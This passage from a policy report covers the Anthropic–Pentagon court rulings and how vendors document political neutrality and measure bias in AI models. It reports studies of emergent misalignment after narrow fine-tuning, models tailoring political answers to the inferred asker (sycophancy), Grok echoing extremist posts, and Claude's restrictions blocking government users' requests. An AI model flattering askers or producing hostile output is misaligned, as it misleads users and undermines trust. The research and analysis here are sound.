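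Hegseth made the formal designation on March 3 under two statutes, which led to two cases. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that supported Anthropic in court, explains the split in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). Anthropic could challenge the use of an older defense procurement law before a trial judge in California, but only the federal appeals court in Washington could review the use of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

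### Judge Lin finds retaliation

Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures in March, and on August 27 she ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. To prove retaliation, the company had to show that its speech was protected, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government would then lose unless it could show that it would have taken the same measures without the speech.

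The government argued that a contract negotiation involves no speech. Lin disagreed, citing *Janus v. AFSCME* (2018), in which the Supreme Court recognized that bargaining with the government can raise matters of great public concern. In her view, Anthropic was speaking on such a matter both when it explained its limits to officials in private and when Amodei defended them in public.

Lin relied largely on the officials' own words in judging their motive. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "corporate virtue-signaling". The designation's entire rationale was in a four-page memorandum by Under Secretary Emil Michael, who wrote that the risk had grown as the company engaged "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". Two days after signing it, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Lin could not reconcile that email with Michael's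 finding that Anthropic was an unacceptable threat.

The government argued that it would have acted the same way if Anthropic had refused the term without saying so publicly. Lin found no support for this. The restrictions had been in place for two years without anyone calling them a security risk. The government had also said in a court filing that it feared Anthropic might secretly alter its models "regardless of" the Pentagon's contractual rights. Lin reasoned that, if so, signing the contract would not have protected the company. The fear also had little basis, since Anthropic could not reach, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and the Pentagon tested each new version before use.

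Lin also distinguished the government's power as a customer from its power to govern. Courts normally weigh a contractor's speech rights against the government's interest in running its operations well, a test the Supreme Court extended from employees to contractors in *Umbehr*. Lin held that this lenient test did not apply because officials had gone far beyond ending a contract by barring Anthropic from all federal work and telling private firms to shun it. She added that Anthropic would win even if the test did apply.

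Lin wrote that the Pentagon is "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice", and her ruling does not stop agencies from lawfully ending their contracts with Anthropic. The company had also accused the government of discriminating by content and viewpoint. EFF, the Cato Institute and two other groups had joined the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) in support of the company. Lin set aside the viewpoint theory in a footnote because the finding of retaliation was enough.

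In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), Joel Thayer objected that the judge's account of the risk gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a critical supplier reserves control over lawful uses of its product. Thayer, who backed the government in the Washington case, accepted that a company may criticize the government and decline its business.

### The D.C. Circuit finds a contract dispute

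Four weeks later, on September 25, the appeals court in Washington ruled for the government by two votes to one. In April, it had refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. In that decision, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in military purchasing during an active conflict.

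Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, agreed with Lin that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety and that the exclusion did the company real harm, but he disagreed about why officials had excluded it. He relied on the order of events, in reasoning that Reason reproduced at length. Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding, and the Pentagon had responded by offering it more work. Amodei published a long essay calling for limits on AI weapons in January 2026, and negotiations continued. Officials excluded the company only when it finally refused the "all lawful uses" term. Katsas acknowledged Hegseth's "pungent statements" but read even the angriest post as a complaint about the contract.

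The majority also had to decide whether a company that openly insists on its terms can be a supply chain risk. The 2018 act covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. Anthropic argued that Congress was worried about hostile actors. The majority took "manipulate" to mean roughly "control", which requires no bad intent. As CCIA quotes the opinion, the test is "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on this point, arguing that Congress had aimed the law at subversion and deceit. She did not reach the First Amendment claim.

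The majority based its case for a security risk partly on Claude's training. Katsas wrote that Anthropic "encodes restrictions into Claude" and that these had more than once stopped the model from carrying out government users' requests. The Northern District of California order gives a milder account of the best-known episode. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem after learning of it. Nothing in the record suggested the agency was dissatisfied with the result.

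### How far the two rulings fit together

Much of the conflict between the two judgments comes from differences in the statutes the courts applied and the actions they reviewed. Lin applied a statute about the risk that an "adversary" may "subvert" a military system, while the appeals court applied one about the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product. A company could fall under the second statute and not the first. Lin also reviewed Trump's order to every agency and Hegseth's ban on private dealings with Anthropic, and government lawyers conceded that the ban had no basis in any statute. The appeals court reviewed only the narrower exclusion under the 2018 act. The government may have excluded Claude from Pentagon systems because Anthropic refused a contract term, and then widened the punishment because Anthropic had embarrassed it.

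That explanation is incomplete. Lin found that the designation under the older statute was also retaliation. Hegseth made both designations of Anthropic on the same day, after the same dispute, and it's very hard to believe that he was punishing speech under one law and enforcing a contract position under the other. The courts also disagreed about fair procedure. Lin held that Anthropic should have had notice and a chance to respond before the designation, while the D.C. Circuit majority was satisfied with prompt notice and a fair hearing afterward.

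Katsas and Lin disagreed about motive because they made different comparisons. Katsas compared Anthropic in February 2026 with Anthropic in earlier years, when it had been just as outspoken but had not yet given a final refusal. Lin compared it with a hypothetical vendor that refused the same term quietly. Katsas's comparison shows that advocacy alone had not provoked the Pentagon, but it doesn't show that a quiet refusal would have brought a government-wide ban and a public denunciation. Lin has better evidence on that question, particularly Michael's memorandum, which lists the company's conduct in the press among the reasons for the designation. A reader could reasonably conclude that the Pentagon wanted to replace Claude because Anthropic refused the term, and that Anthropic's public criticism explains much of how harshly the Pentagon treated it.

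The Washington ruling may not last. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company warned of "virtually unchecked power" over contractors who have shown no hostility. It also pointed to the conflict with Lin's ruling. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* on the legal site Lawfare, criticized the panel for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind. The full court had not acted by November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably take the case. Morse cited three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch.

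In California, the government had appealed Lin's provisional March order, but both sides had agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

### Refusing a neutrality term

Neither ruling would give much help to a vendor that declines to promise neutrality and loses the contract. Lin repeatedly left agencies free to choose their suppliers. Katsas wrote that the First Amendment did not oblige the Pentagon to continue a relationship it considered a security risk, and he treated a company's refusal of a term as an ordinary reason to end one. Rozenshtein, who thinks the neutrality order is likely constitutional, filed a brief on Anthropic's side in Washington. These positions are compatible, because a government may be entitled to set terms for what it buys and still break the law in how it treats a company that refuses them.

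The vendor would have one argument that went untested in Anthropic's case. The "all lawful uses" term concerned what the military could do with Claude, while a neutrality term concerns what the model says about politics. If training a model to discuss politics in a certain way is expression, a vendor that refuses the term is refusing to change its own speech. It would then not be enough for the government to reply that the dispute is contractual, and a court would have to consider whether the government may impose the condition at all. The D.C. Circuit majority did not have to consider this because it treated Anthropic's claim as one about retaliation for advocacy. A vendor that could comply by using a separate system prompt would still have a weak case.

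The ban on discretionary refusals in GSA's abandoned March draft was much closer to the term Anthropic rejected, because it applied to all requests, political or not. A vendor that rejected the ban would have been in nearly the same position as Anthropic, except that it would have been dealing with a civilian agency, which could not easily have cited a war as justification.

Under Katsas's reasoning, if a vendor rejects a neutrality term and publicly denounces it on the same day, the government can attribute any later action against the vendor to the refusal rather than the criticism. A vendor that signs the contract, complies with it and then loses it after its chief executive attacks the policy would have a much stronger retaliation claim, because the government couldn't point to a refused term. This gives companies that want to criticize the rules a reason to accept them first.

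An agency might also try to go beyond ending the contract and label a vendor a supply chain risk because of its model's politics. The majority's broad reading of "manipulate" makes this easier to imagine, since developers control their models' political behavior as they do the models' other limits. But the 2018 act also requires a written finding that exclusion is necessary for national security and that no milder measure is reasonably available, and the neutrality terms are mandatory only outside national security systems. An official who thought a benefits chatbot leaned left would find it very hard to show that national security required excluding its developer, since the agency could buy another model instead.

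## How a vendor would build a compliant model and document it

A vendor that accepts a neutrality term has to make its product comply and keep records that an official can check. Developers, and the companies that build on their models, can change a model's political behavior at several points, from the text it first learns from to the documents it consults while answering. Early changes are expensive and affect every customer, while late changes are cheap and easy to document but don't remove any political lean the model acquired in training.

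Suppose a small company sells the Energy Department a chatbot for its public website through a GSA contract. The company licenses the model from a large developer and made none of the early decisions that shaped it. It writes the system prompt and connects the chatbot to the department's web pages. Energy's clause requires even-handed default answers, and GSA's requires reasonable efforts at accuracy and prompt notice of certain changes.

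### Training data

In pre-training, a developer can leave out some sources and give others more weight, but this is an imprecise way to correct a political lean. Millions of documents, most of which never mention tax, together shape how a model answers tax questions, and removing an opinion magazine also removes its facts and good prose. The developer sees the full effect only after training a model, which can take months and cost tens of millions of dollars or more, so no developer would do this for one agency's chatbot.

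The records consist of a list of sources and the rules for filtering them. They don't show how the model answers, but an auditor could use them to judge the vendor's intent. A rule that excluded one party's news outlets, for example, would be hard to explain, unlike one that excluded spam.

### Post-training and behavior specifications

Developers do most of their deliberate shaping of a model's political behavior in post-training. They write principles for how the model should handle contested subjects, gather political requests, and have the model write several answers to each. People or another language model then score the answers against those principles. Training adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely, and the developers check whether the model responds the same way to requests that were not used in training.

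The principles often come from a behavior specification, a developer's written account of how its model should act. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec told models to have no agenda of their own, describe significant views fairly, and not give poorly supported opinions undue weight. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, compares the model's role to that of a judge, a mediator or a civil servant. It says Claude should offer balanced information on contested questions, use neutral terms and generally not volunteer opinions on divisive issues. It also warns against false balance and calls for a plain answer where the evidence is clear. Both documents therefore favor a plain "yes" to the question about climate change, even though that answer could breach Energy's clause.

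A specification has no effect until training or a prompt applies it. Anthropic said in November 2025 that it rewards Claude during training for answers that fit a list of character traits. One trait is to avoid rhetoric that could unduly change people's political views. Another is to answer so that a reader could not tell whether Claude was conservative or liberal. An auditor can compare these aims with the model's answers, but would learn more from the instructions given to graders and from samples of answers that scored well and badly, because in practice "balanced" means whatever the graders reward. Developers rarely publish these instructions or samples.

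### When a narrow correction spreads

A developer or an integrator might try to correct a single political lean by fine-tuning the model on a few hundred new examples. This costs far less than a full round of post-training, but it can change answers on subjects the examples don't cover.

Jan Betley and colleagues drew attention to this problem in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplied insecure computer code without warning the user. On eight selected questions unrelated to code, about a fifth of the new model's answers were harmful or hostile to humans, while the original model gave none. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class. The model had apparently learned something about both the code and the intent behind it. *Activation Steering for Aligned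 Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports a similar result for Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta. Fine-tuning on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7 percent.

*Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat, 2026) describes a political version of the experiment that needed far fewer examples. The researchers fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-4.1 on left-leaning, right-leaning and balanced answers to the same 200 economics questions, all written in dry academic prose. Another language model then scored the political lean of each copy's answers on other subjects, and the researchers subtracted the original model's score to measure the shift. Training on right-leaning economics answers moved the model to the right on subjects such as criminal justice and the environment, and training on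 left-leaning ones moved it to the left. Smaller shifts appeared even in answers about vacations and food. On open questions about particular groups of people, 28 percent of the right-trained model's answers contained extreme views that the questions had not asked for, compared with none of the original model's.

Training on the balanced answers also moved the model to the right. A vendor could therefore train on even-handed material in good faith and still shift the model's politics. It is unclear whether that would be a fault, because language models usually lean left and the shift may have brought this one closer to the middle. The vendor might also miss the shift in an ordinary quality check, because scores on a standard test of school mathematics changed by no more than one percentage point.

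The direction of a shift can also be hard to predict. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) trained two copies of an open-weight model on about 100 favorite sports teams each, one list from the American South and the other from coastal states. Terry expected the Southern copy to become more conservative and the coastal copy more liberal, but both changed in much the same way, becoming more supportive of gun rights and abortion. Terry suggests they may simply have learned to express opinions, or become less coherent.

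These datasets were much narrower than what a large developer uses in post-training. Graham and colleagues still found the effect after mixing in generic examples, and also with 50 questions and answers about workplace policy, the kind of material an integrator might use. The risk is probably greatest for a company that fine-tunes a finished model for one agency and tests it only on that agency's work.

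Researchers have found partial remedies. *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a way to find the neurons that govern a model's political stance across many topics and inhibit them during fine-tuning, which reduced the spread to other topics by 20 percent on average. In the Llama experiment, the researchers steered the model toward honesty by adjusting its internal signals as it ran, which cut the rate of misaligned answers to between 20.8 and 24.2 percent. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues found that a model's internal signals before fine-tuning could help predict how well it would answer particular questions afterward. All three methods require access to the model's internals, which a reseller of a closed model doesn't have.

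### The system prompt

A system prompt takes effect immediately and applies only to the service that uses it. The company selling the Energy Department's chatbot could tell the model to explain the department's programs, take no position on policy disputes, and present the main arguments with equal care if a visitor asks for them. An official can read the whole prompt and compare it with earlier versions, so no other method leaves clearer evidence of what the vendor wanted.

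The model still has to interpret those instructions, and a faulty prompt led to Grok's "MechaHitler" posts of July 2025. xAI blamed an update to the code that supplied instructions to Grok on the social network X, not the underlying model. For 16 hours, Grok had instructions not to be afraid of offending politically correct people, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human. xAI said this wording led Grok to echo users' extremist posts when it should have refused. The company tested the instructions to find the lines responsible and removed them.

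None of those lines instructed Grok to praise Hitler. An auditor who read them in advance might have objected to the one about political correctness, but probably wouldn't have predicted that Grok would praise Hitler. So a vendor needs to test a prompt as well as disclose it.

The vendor also needs to repeat the test whenever the model changes. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) reports 2,693 sets of scores on political questionnaires from models given different prompts, before and after fine-tuning. The prompt and the fine-tuning each affected the scores, and so did the combination of the two. A prompt that produces balanced answers from one version of a model may therefore fail with the next. Prompts seem to have a smaller effect than fine-tuning. When Graham and colleagues put five of their economics examples in a system prompt, GPT-4.1 moved in the same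 direction as the fine-tuned model but not as far.

### Filters and retrieved documents

An output filter is usually a smaller model that checks each answer before the visitor sees it and blocks or replaces some of them. It can catch an answer that endorses a candidate. It is much worse at detecting that an answer left out half of the evidence, which is the more likely fault in a government chatbot. A filter can also create bias, for example by blocking criticism of one party more often than criticism of the other. An auditor can use the filter's log to count the blocked answers on each side.

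Retrieval gives the model selected documents along with the visitor's question, and the model can cite them in its answer. This is probably the best way to keep answers about a rebate program accurate. But the choice of documents also matters politically. If the chatbot draws on Energy Department pages that argue for the administration's energy policy, it will tend to repeat the argument. Such answers may conflict with the contractor's promise that default answers favor no viewpoint, even though the agency wrote the pages. The agency and the contractor should agree in the contract on how to treat them.

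Retrieval creates a useful record for auditors. According to Zava, GSA's October clause requires the contractor to provide a summary of the sources the system retrieved, if the system records them. An auditor can check each answer against its source, which is necessary because a model can cite a document and still misrepresent it.

| Method | Precision | Cost | Changes weights that other customers use? | Evidence for an auditor |
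|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Low | Very high | Yes | Source lists and filtering rules |
| Post-training on written principles | Good for general habits, weaker for single topics | High | Yes, unless the developer makes a separate version | Specification, grading instructions, test scores |
| Narrow fine-tuning | Uncertain, with effects on other topics | Low to moderate | No, if the vendor trains a separate copy | Training examples, tests before and after |
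| System prompt | Good, but depends on how the model interprets it | Very low | No | The full text and its earlier versions |
| Output filter | Good for named content, poor for omissions | Low, plus some wrongly blocked answers | No | Blocking rules and logs |
| Retrieval with citations | Good for questions the documents cover | Moderate, since someone must maintain the collection | No | The documents and a record of which ones the model used |

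For the Energy chatbot, the sensible combination is a developer's model with a published specification, a short system prompt and retrieval from an agreed set of pages. The company could skip fine-tuning unless testing revealed a problem that a prompt couldn't fix.

### A compliance file for the chatbot

The law firm Crowell advises contractors to start by listing the documents they already have. The table below does this for the Energy chatbot, using the four items agencies must request under Vought's memorandum and the longer list of optional items. Process documents record what someone did to make the model accurate and even-handed, and result documents record how the model answered.

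| Item | OMB list | What the developer can supply | What the reseller can supply | What it shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable use policy | Minimum | The original policy | A copy, plus its own rules for the chatbot | Rules for users, and nothing about neutrality |
| Model, system or data card | Minimum | The card | A copy of whatever the developer publishes | Mostly process, with some results for the original model |
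| User guides | Minimum | Guides to the model | A guide to the chatbot | How to use the product properly |
| Complaint channel | Minimum | A contact for faults in the model | An inbox and a log of complaints | Process, while the log gives some evidence of results |
| Training steps that affect accuracy | Optional | A description | Nothing beyond published material | Process |
| System prompts | Optional | Its own standing instructions | The prompt it wrote | Process |
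| Filters | Optional | Types of output that its filters block | The same for any filter it added | Process |
| Red teaming | Optional | Tests of the model | Tests of the finished chatbot | Process, and results if it includes the failures |
| Foreign training, and changes made for other governments | Optional | A full answer | Usually nothing | Process |
| Bias tests and their methods | Optional | Scores for the original model | Scores for the finished chatbot | Result |
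| Scores on ambiguous and straightforward questions | Optional | Scores for the original model | Scores for the finished chatbot | Result |
| Customer controls and citations | Optional | Features of the model service | Features of the chatbot | Neither, but they help the agency check answers |
| Changes by intermediaries | Optional | Nothing, unless the reseller tells it | A full account | Process |

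The vendor should add the developer's behavior specification. OMB didn't put specifications or grading instructions on either list, but the executive order mentions specifications as one way to disclose ideological judgments. A specification is also the best available evidence of what the developer intended, which matters because the order bans intentional ideological judgments.

GSA's October clause asks for reasonable efforts at factual accuracy, which a vendor can prove with records of sensible work even if the chatbot sometimes makes mistakes. Under the Department of Energy's truth-seeking principle, the contractor warrants that it used "reasonably designed processes" to promote factual answers, but the department's neutrality principle requires it to ensure that default answers promote no viewpoint, which it can prove only with results.

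The company needs test results as well as good process records. In the GPT-4.1 experiment, the balanced economics data shifted the model's politics, even though it would have looked excellent in a compliance file. Test results can also mislead if the developer trained the model on the test questions, so the company should run its own paired prompts on the finished chatbot, using questions about energy that the developer has probably not seen. The Energy Department's clause also calls for a yearly recheck, but it describes the tests as "Contractor provided, government approved Government-defined test suites". That doesn't make clear who writes them, so the company should settle the question before signing.

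The vendor should also save the test questions and the chatbot's full answers, because nobody could rerun the tests on the same model once its weights were deleted. Zava reports that when a contract ends, GSA's clause requires the contractor to delete any fine-tuned weights it made for the government unless an official directs otherwise in writing.

### What the reseller cannot find out

Crowell warns that failing to meet a material requirement could lead to liability under the False Claims Act, which penalizes companies that knowingly make false claims for federal money. A reseller takes a serious risk if it fills the gaps in its column by certifying facts about a model's training that it doesn't know. It would do better to write "the developer does not disclose this."

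In an example from the law firm Baker Botts, a 200-person company sells a document analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. Its only agreement with the AI developer is a set of standard click-through terms that it can't negotiate. GSA's March 2026 draft would still have required the company to certify that the developer complied with every provision. The June draft assigned duties to each type of company in the supply chain, but Jenner & Block noted that some developers might not know they were supporting a federal contract. BSA, a software trade group, asked GSA to limit the June clause to developers because companies that merely provide a model as a service would probably be unable to comply.

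The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement said more specifically that an integrator can document how it configured the prompt, how it checked the retrieval system, and what it found when it sampled the answers. Information about training data, internal test methods and the model's inner workings remains with the developer. The June draft also gave contractors 30 days after award to certify whether anyone had configured the model to comply with foreign laws or policies, which the Coalition said developers typically don't disclose. The OMB's optional list includes a similar item, so contractors could face the same problem with any agency.

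A reseller can reduce the problem by choosing a developer that publishes a detailed model card, its system prompts and its own bias tests. It could also ask the developer for a contractual promise to report changes, though a small customer has little leverage. The Coalition's best suggestion was for GSA to negotiate terms with the major developers itself and publish a list of those it accepts. Each developer would then answer the government's questions only once, and resellers would no longer have to vouch for things they cannot check.

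Like Vought's memorandum, Energy's clause makes some allowance for such gaps, here for facts about a model's data that a contractor can't reasonably know. It makes none when a model's default answers aren't neutral, so the reseller could be held responsible for a political lean it didn't cause. The reseller can test for the lean and try to correct it with a prompt, or switch to another model.

### Seven days to report a change

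GSA's seven-day deadline for reporting a material increase in bias also covers changes that weaken safety guardrails or make answers less truthful, as Will reported. According to Zava, the contractor must describe the change, its purpose, how the contractor evaluated it and any negative effects it found.

The seven days begin when the contractor identifies the change, which may be long after it happened. A company that tests its chatbot every three months could run a more biased version for most of that time without having to give notice. A company that tests often therefore has more to report than one that rarely tests. The government's right to run its own tests partly offsets this, and the contractor must make best efforts to provide the tools for testing the system that visitors use.

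To take the duty seriously, the company would need to record the exact versions of the model, the prompt, the filters and the document collection. It would run a fixed set of paired prompts before and after every change it makes or learns about. It would also run them on a schedule, in case the developer changes something without announcing it. Someone would then have to decide whether any difference was material and record the date of the decision.

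The test has to be fairly large. Suppose the chatbot treats the two sides unevenly in 5 percent of paired requests. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise to 10 percent at the usual significance level, the company needs about 430 pairs for each version. Detecting a rise to 8 percent takes more than 1,000. A company that ran the test every week should also expect two or three false alarms a year. A computer can easily run this many pairs, but a person would have to read the doubtful cases. GSA hasn't said whether a rise from 5 to 8 percent would be material.

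A reseller that uses another company's model often won't know about a change unless the developer publishes release notes, a problem the Coalition raised about nearly identical wording in the June draft. The October wording is tolerable for resellers because they can't identify a change they have no way of seeing. The deadline is shorter for a material violation of the clause, which the contractor must report within 72 hours, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

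Energy's clause is harder on the reseller because it requires advance written notice of changes that are reasonably likely to affect neutrality or accuracy, and a reseller may learn of a change only after it happens. For training data, the contractor has to report only what it knows and is allowed to disclose, but the clause doesn't limit the requirement this way for changes to the model's design or safety policies.

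Planned replacements are easier to manage. GSA's clause requires a contractor to make reasonable efforts to let the agency use the old and new versions side by side before the old one is replaced, for at least 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. If another company controls the retirement date, the contractor has five business days to pass on that company's notice. Anthropic, for example, gave developers 61 days' notice that it would retire one version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on November 30, 2026. An integrator using that version had two months to run its paired prompts on the successor, rewrite the system prompt if the answers had shifted, and give the agency new results.

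## How political bias is measured and what the tests have found

The paired prompts that this company would run on a successor model are one way to test for political bias. Researchers also give models questionnaires, compare their answers with opinion polls, ask them to write about political issues, have another model score realistic conversations, and show answers to people from both parties. Most tests that measure the direction of bias place models left of center in American terms. But which models lean most varies from test to test, and rewording a question can change the result.

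Officials haven't chosen among these methods. Hall noted in *AI's Political Architecture* that the administration wanted AI free of ideological bias but had not yet explained how to define or measure it. Vought's memorandum mentions paired prompts only as an example, so a vendor could give an agency almost any kind of score.

### Questionnaires with fixed answers

The best-known questionnaire is the Political Compass Test, a quiz on a public website. Respondents react to 62 propositions, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people", by choosing one of four answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. A weighted sum of the answers places the respondent on an economic scale from left to right and a social scale from libertarian to authoritarian. Researchers began giving the quiz to ChatGPT soon after its release and usually placed it on the libertarian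 left.

The result depends heavily on how the tester asks. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, found that 10 of 12 earlier studies had pressed models to choose one of the four answers. One prompt that got GPT-3.5 to choose said that the questioner would otherwise lose their job. Without such pressure, three of the four OpenAI models they tested never chose an answer, and the fourth did so once. Of 100 such "invalid" answers sampled from ten models, 63 percent set out arguments for both sides, which is arguably what a neutral model should do.

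Small changes in wording also changed the models' answers. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when asked for its "view". For the two models the researchers examined most closely, such substitutions moved the overall result by more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the same quiz.

The researchers also asked both models to express an opinion in a more natural form, such as a blog post. The models switched sides on about a third of the propositions, always from agreeing to disagreeing. The multiple-choice format had probably encouraged them to agree with whatever statement they saw. Most of the changes on economic questions were toward the right, so the models had looked more left-wing in the multiple-choice test than they did in their written opinions.

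Those models date from 2023, but newer ones have the same problem. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) reports results from 300 variations of the quiz on eight open-weight models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families, in 14 languages. Most of the models' average positions were still on the libertarian left, but the phrasing of the instructions, the language and the answer format all significantly affected the results.

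An average over hundreds of versions is fairly good evidence of the direction of political bias, but a score from one version is very weak evidence. Even the average is little help in predicting how the Energy Department's chatbot would treat a visitor, because visitors rarely ask a chatbot to rate its agreement with a slogan.

### Comparison with opinion surveys

A questionnaire's designers decide which answers count as left or right. Testers can avoid relying on that judgment by giving a model questions from a real poll and comparing its answers with the answers Democrats and Republicans gave.

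Suppose a poll asks how serious a problem gun violence is and offers four answers, from "very serious" to "not a problem". The model always picks the second. Among Democrats, 60 percent pick the first answer, 20 percent the second, and 10 percent each of the others, so their answers are on average 0.9 steps from the model's. Republicans split 20, 20, 30 and 30 percent, which puts them 1.1 steps away. Statisticians call this measure the Wasserstein distance. The tester counts the question as one on which the model is closer to Democrats, although the model is almost as close to Republicans.

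*Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) applied the method to 1,540 questions from Pew Research surveys. It tested GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1. Each model was closer to Democrats on 57 to 63 percent of the questions, and on 75 to 82 percent of the 293 questions that most divided the parties. All six also scored left of center on the Political Compass Test and on a shorter Pew questionnaire.

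The researchers then added a sentence saying the person asking was a conservative Republican and wanted the model's view. On the 500 most partisan questions, the share of answers closer to Democrats fell from 70–77 percent to 14–43 percent. When the sentence said "progressive Democrat" instead, the share rose to 85–93 percent.

Törnberg and Schimmel think models treat an anonymous questioner as a researcher who expects liberal answers. When they asked the models what the questioner wanted to hear, without giving any hint of the person's politics, the models picked the Democrats' preferred answer 75 percent of the time. Introducing the questioner as a university researcher barely changed the results, as this theory predicts.

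The lopsided shift is weaker evidence for the theory than it looks, because a model that already sides with Democrats on three-quarters of the questions has little room to move further left. The researchers also concede that a model's statement about what someone wants to hear may not reveal how it produced its answer. But the swing toward Republicans is large, whatever the cause. The same model can answer like a Democrat or a Republican depending on who seems to be asking, so a single survey score doesn't describe a fixed trait.

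A test on real accounts found a much smaller effect. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from the Algorithms+Elections Project, describes an experiment at Princeton with 160 ChatGPT users in five states, just before the 2026 midterm elections. Each person asked the same questions about candidates, the administration, voting and local election news, twice with ChatGPT's memory of past conversations on and twice with it off. Two AI models from different companies rated every answer from −3 (favors Democrats) to +3 (favors Republicans), with no indication of which setting had produced it.

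With memory on, answers moved toward the user's party by a tenth of a standard deviation, a very small shift. The shift came from what the answers emphasized, and the team found no substantial difference in tone or sources. ChatGPT told people how to vote in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. These results are preliminary and concern election information, which gives a model less room to take sides than Pew's opinion questions do. Still, they suggest that the large swings in the survey experiment are uncommon in ordinary use. An agency could remove this source of slant by giving its chatbot no memory of visitors.

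Testers can also measure political bias against parliamentary votes instead of polls. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (Chen and Elderson Nosti, 2026) has models predict votes in parliament and compares the predictions with the recorded votes. This method ties a model's position to how parties actually voted, and testers can repeat it in other countries. However, like a political quiz, it tests models on something that visitors to a government website are unlikely to ask for.

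### Writing about political issues

People often use chatbots to draft text, so some researchers test models on writing requests. For *IssueBench*, Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) collected real requests for writing help and removed the subject from each, leaving 3,916 templates such as "write a blog about", with the users' spelling mistakes intact. They then inserted 212 political issues, each in neutral, positive and negative versions, such as "capitalism", "capitalism being good" and "capitalism being bad". This gave almost 2.5 million possible prompts, of which they used 636,000.

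A language model, Llama 3.1 70B, labeled every text on a five-point scale from "only pro" to "only con", with a separate label for refusals. If at least half of a model's texts on an issue got the same label, the researchers counted that label as the model's stance. They checked Llama's labels against 500 texts that people had labeled. Llama often confused "only" with "mostly", but it almost never mistook a text in favor for one against.

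The eight models tested in November 2024 had a clear stance, which could be neutral, on at least 70 percent of the neutrally worded issues. Of the 212 issues, GPT-4o mini's responses were consistently neutral on 69, including the ethics of abortion, and consistently for or against on 111. Few people would object to its responses opposing domestic violence, but others favored gender-inclusive language and reducing carbon emissions, on which Americans disagree.

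For 20 issues, the researchers could compare the models with American voters who had answered questions on the website iSideWith. They scored positions from −1 to +1 by subtracting the share against from the share in favor. On the death penalty, Democrats scored −0.04, almost evenly split, while the largest model in each family scored about −0.5. The models were closer to Democrats than to Republicans on 17 of the 20 issues, with an average gap of about 0.3 from Democrats and 0.8 from Republicans. On ten issues, they were more extreme than either party.

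The comparison is limited because the site's users are volunteers and because Röttger and colleagues don't know whether the 20 issues represent American politics as a whole. The larger set of neutral prompts is more useful to an agency because it shows what a model writes when the user hasn't asked for a particular side, which is the kind of default answer the Energy Department's clause governs.

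The positive and negative versions tested whether a model would argue the side a user asked for. GPT-4o mini did so for 79 percent of the positive requests and 93 percent of the negative ones, though it often added a point for the other side. A user who had asked for a one-sided speech might consider these added points interference, even if the vendor considers them balance. A strong default stance made it harder to get a model to argue the opposite side.

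A similar test in Sweden had a different result, with the models mostly ending up near the middle of Swedish politics and favoring no party. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) describes how researchers gave Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, GPT, Grok and Mistral 77 writing tasks on 107 Swedish issues. The researchers classified about 148,000 texts as positive, negative or neutral and compared them with the parties' positions in the 2026 election. GPT wrote mainly neutral and balanced texts, while Grok deviated significantly on migration, crime and gender.

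The results probably differ from IssueBench's partly because Swedish parties disagree about different things than American ones do. A position that divides Republicans from Democrats may be mainstream in Sweden. The Swedish study also used newer models, and a model that writes more neutral texts will end up nearer the middle.

### Paired prompts

Anthropic tests models for political bias with paired prompts. In one pair, described in eWeek's article *Anthropic*, a model has to argue that the Affordable Care Act strengthens healthcare and then that it weakens healthcare. The model would score low if it wrote three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other.

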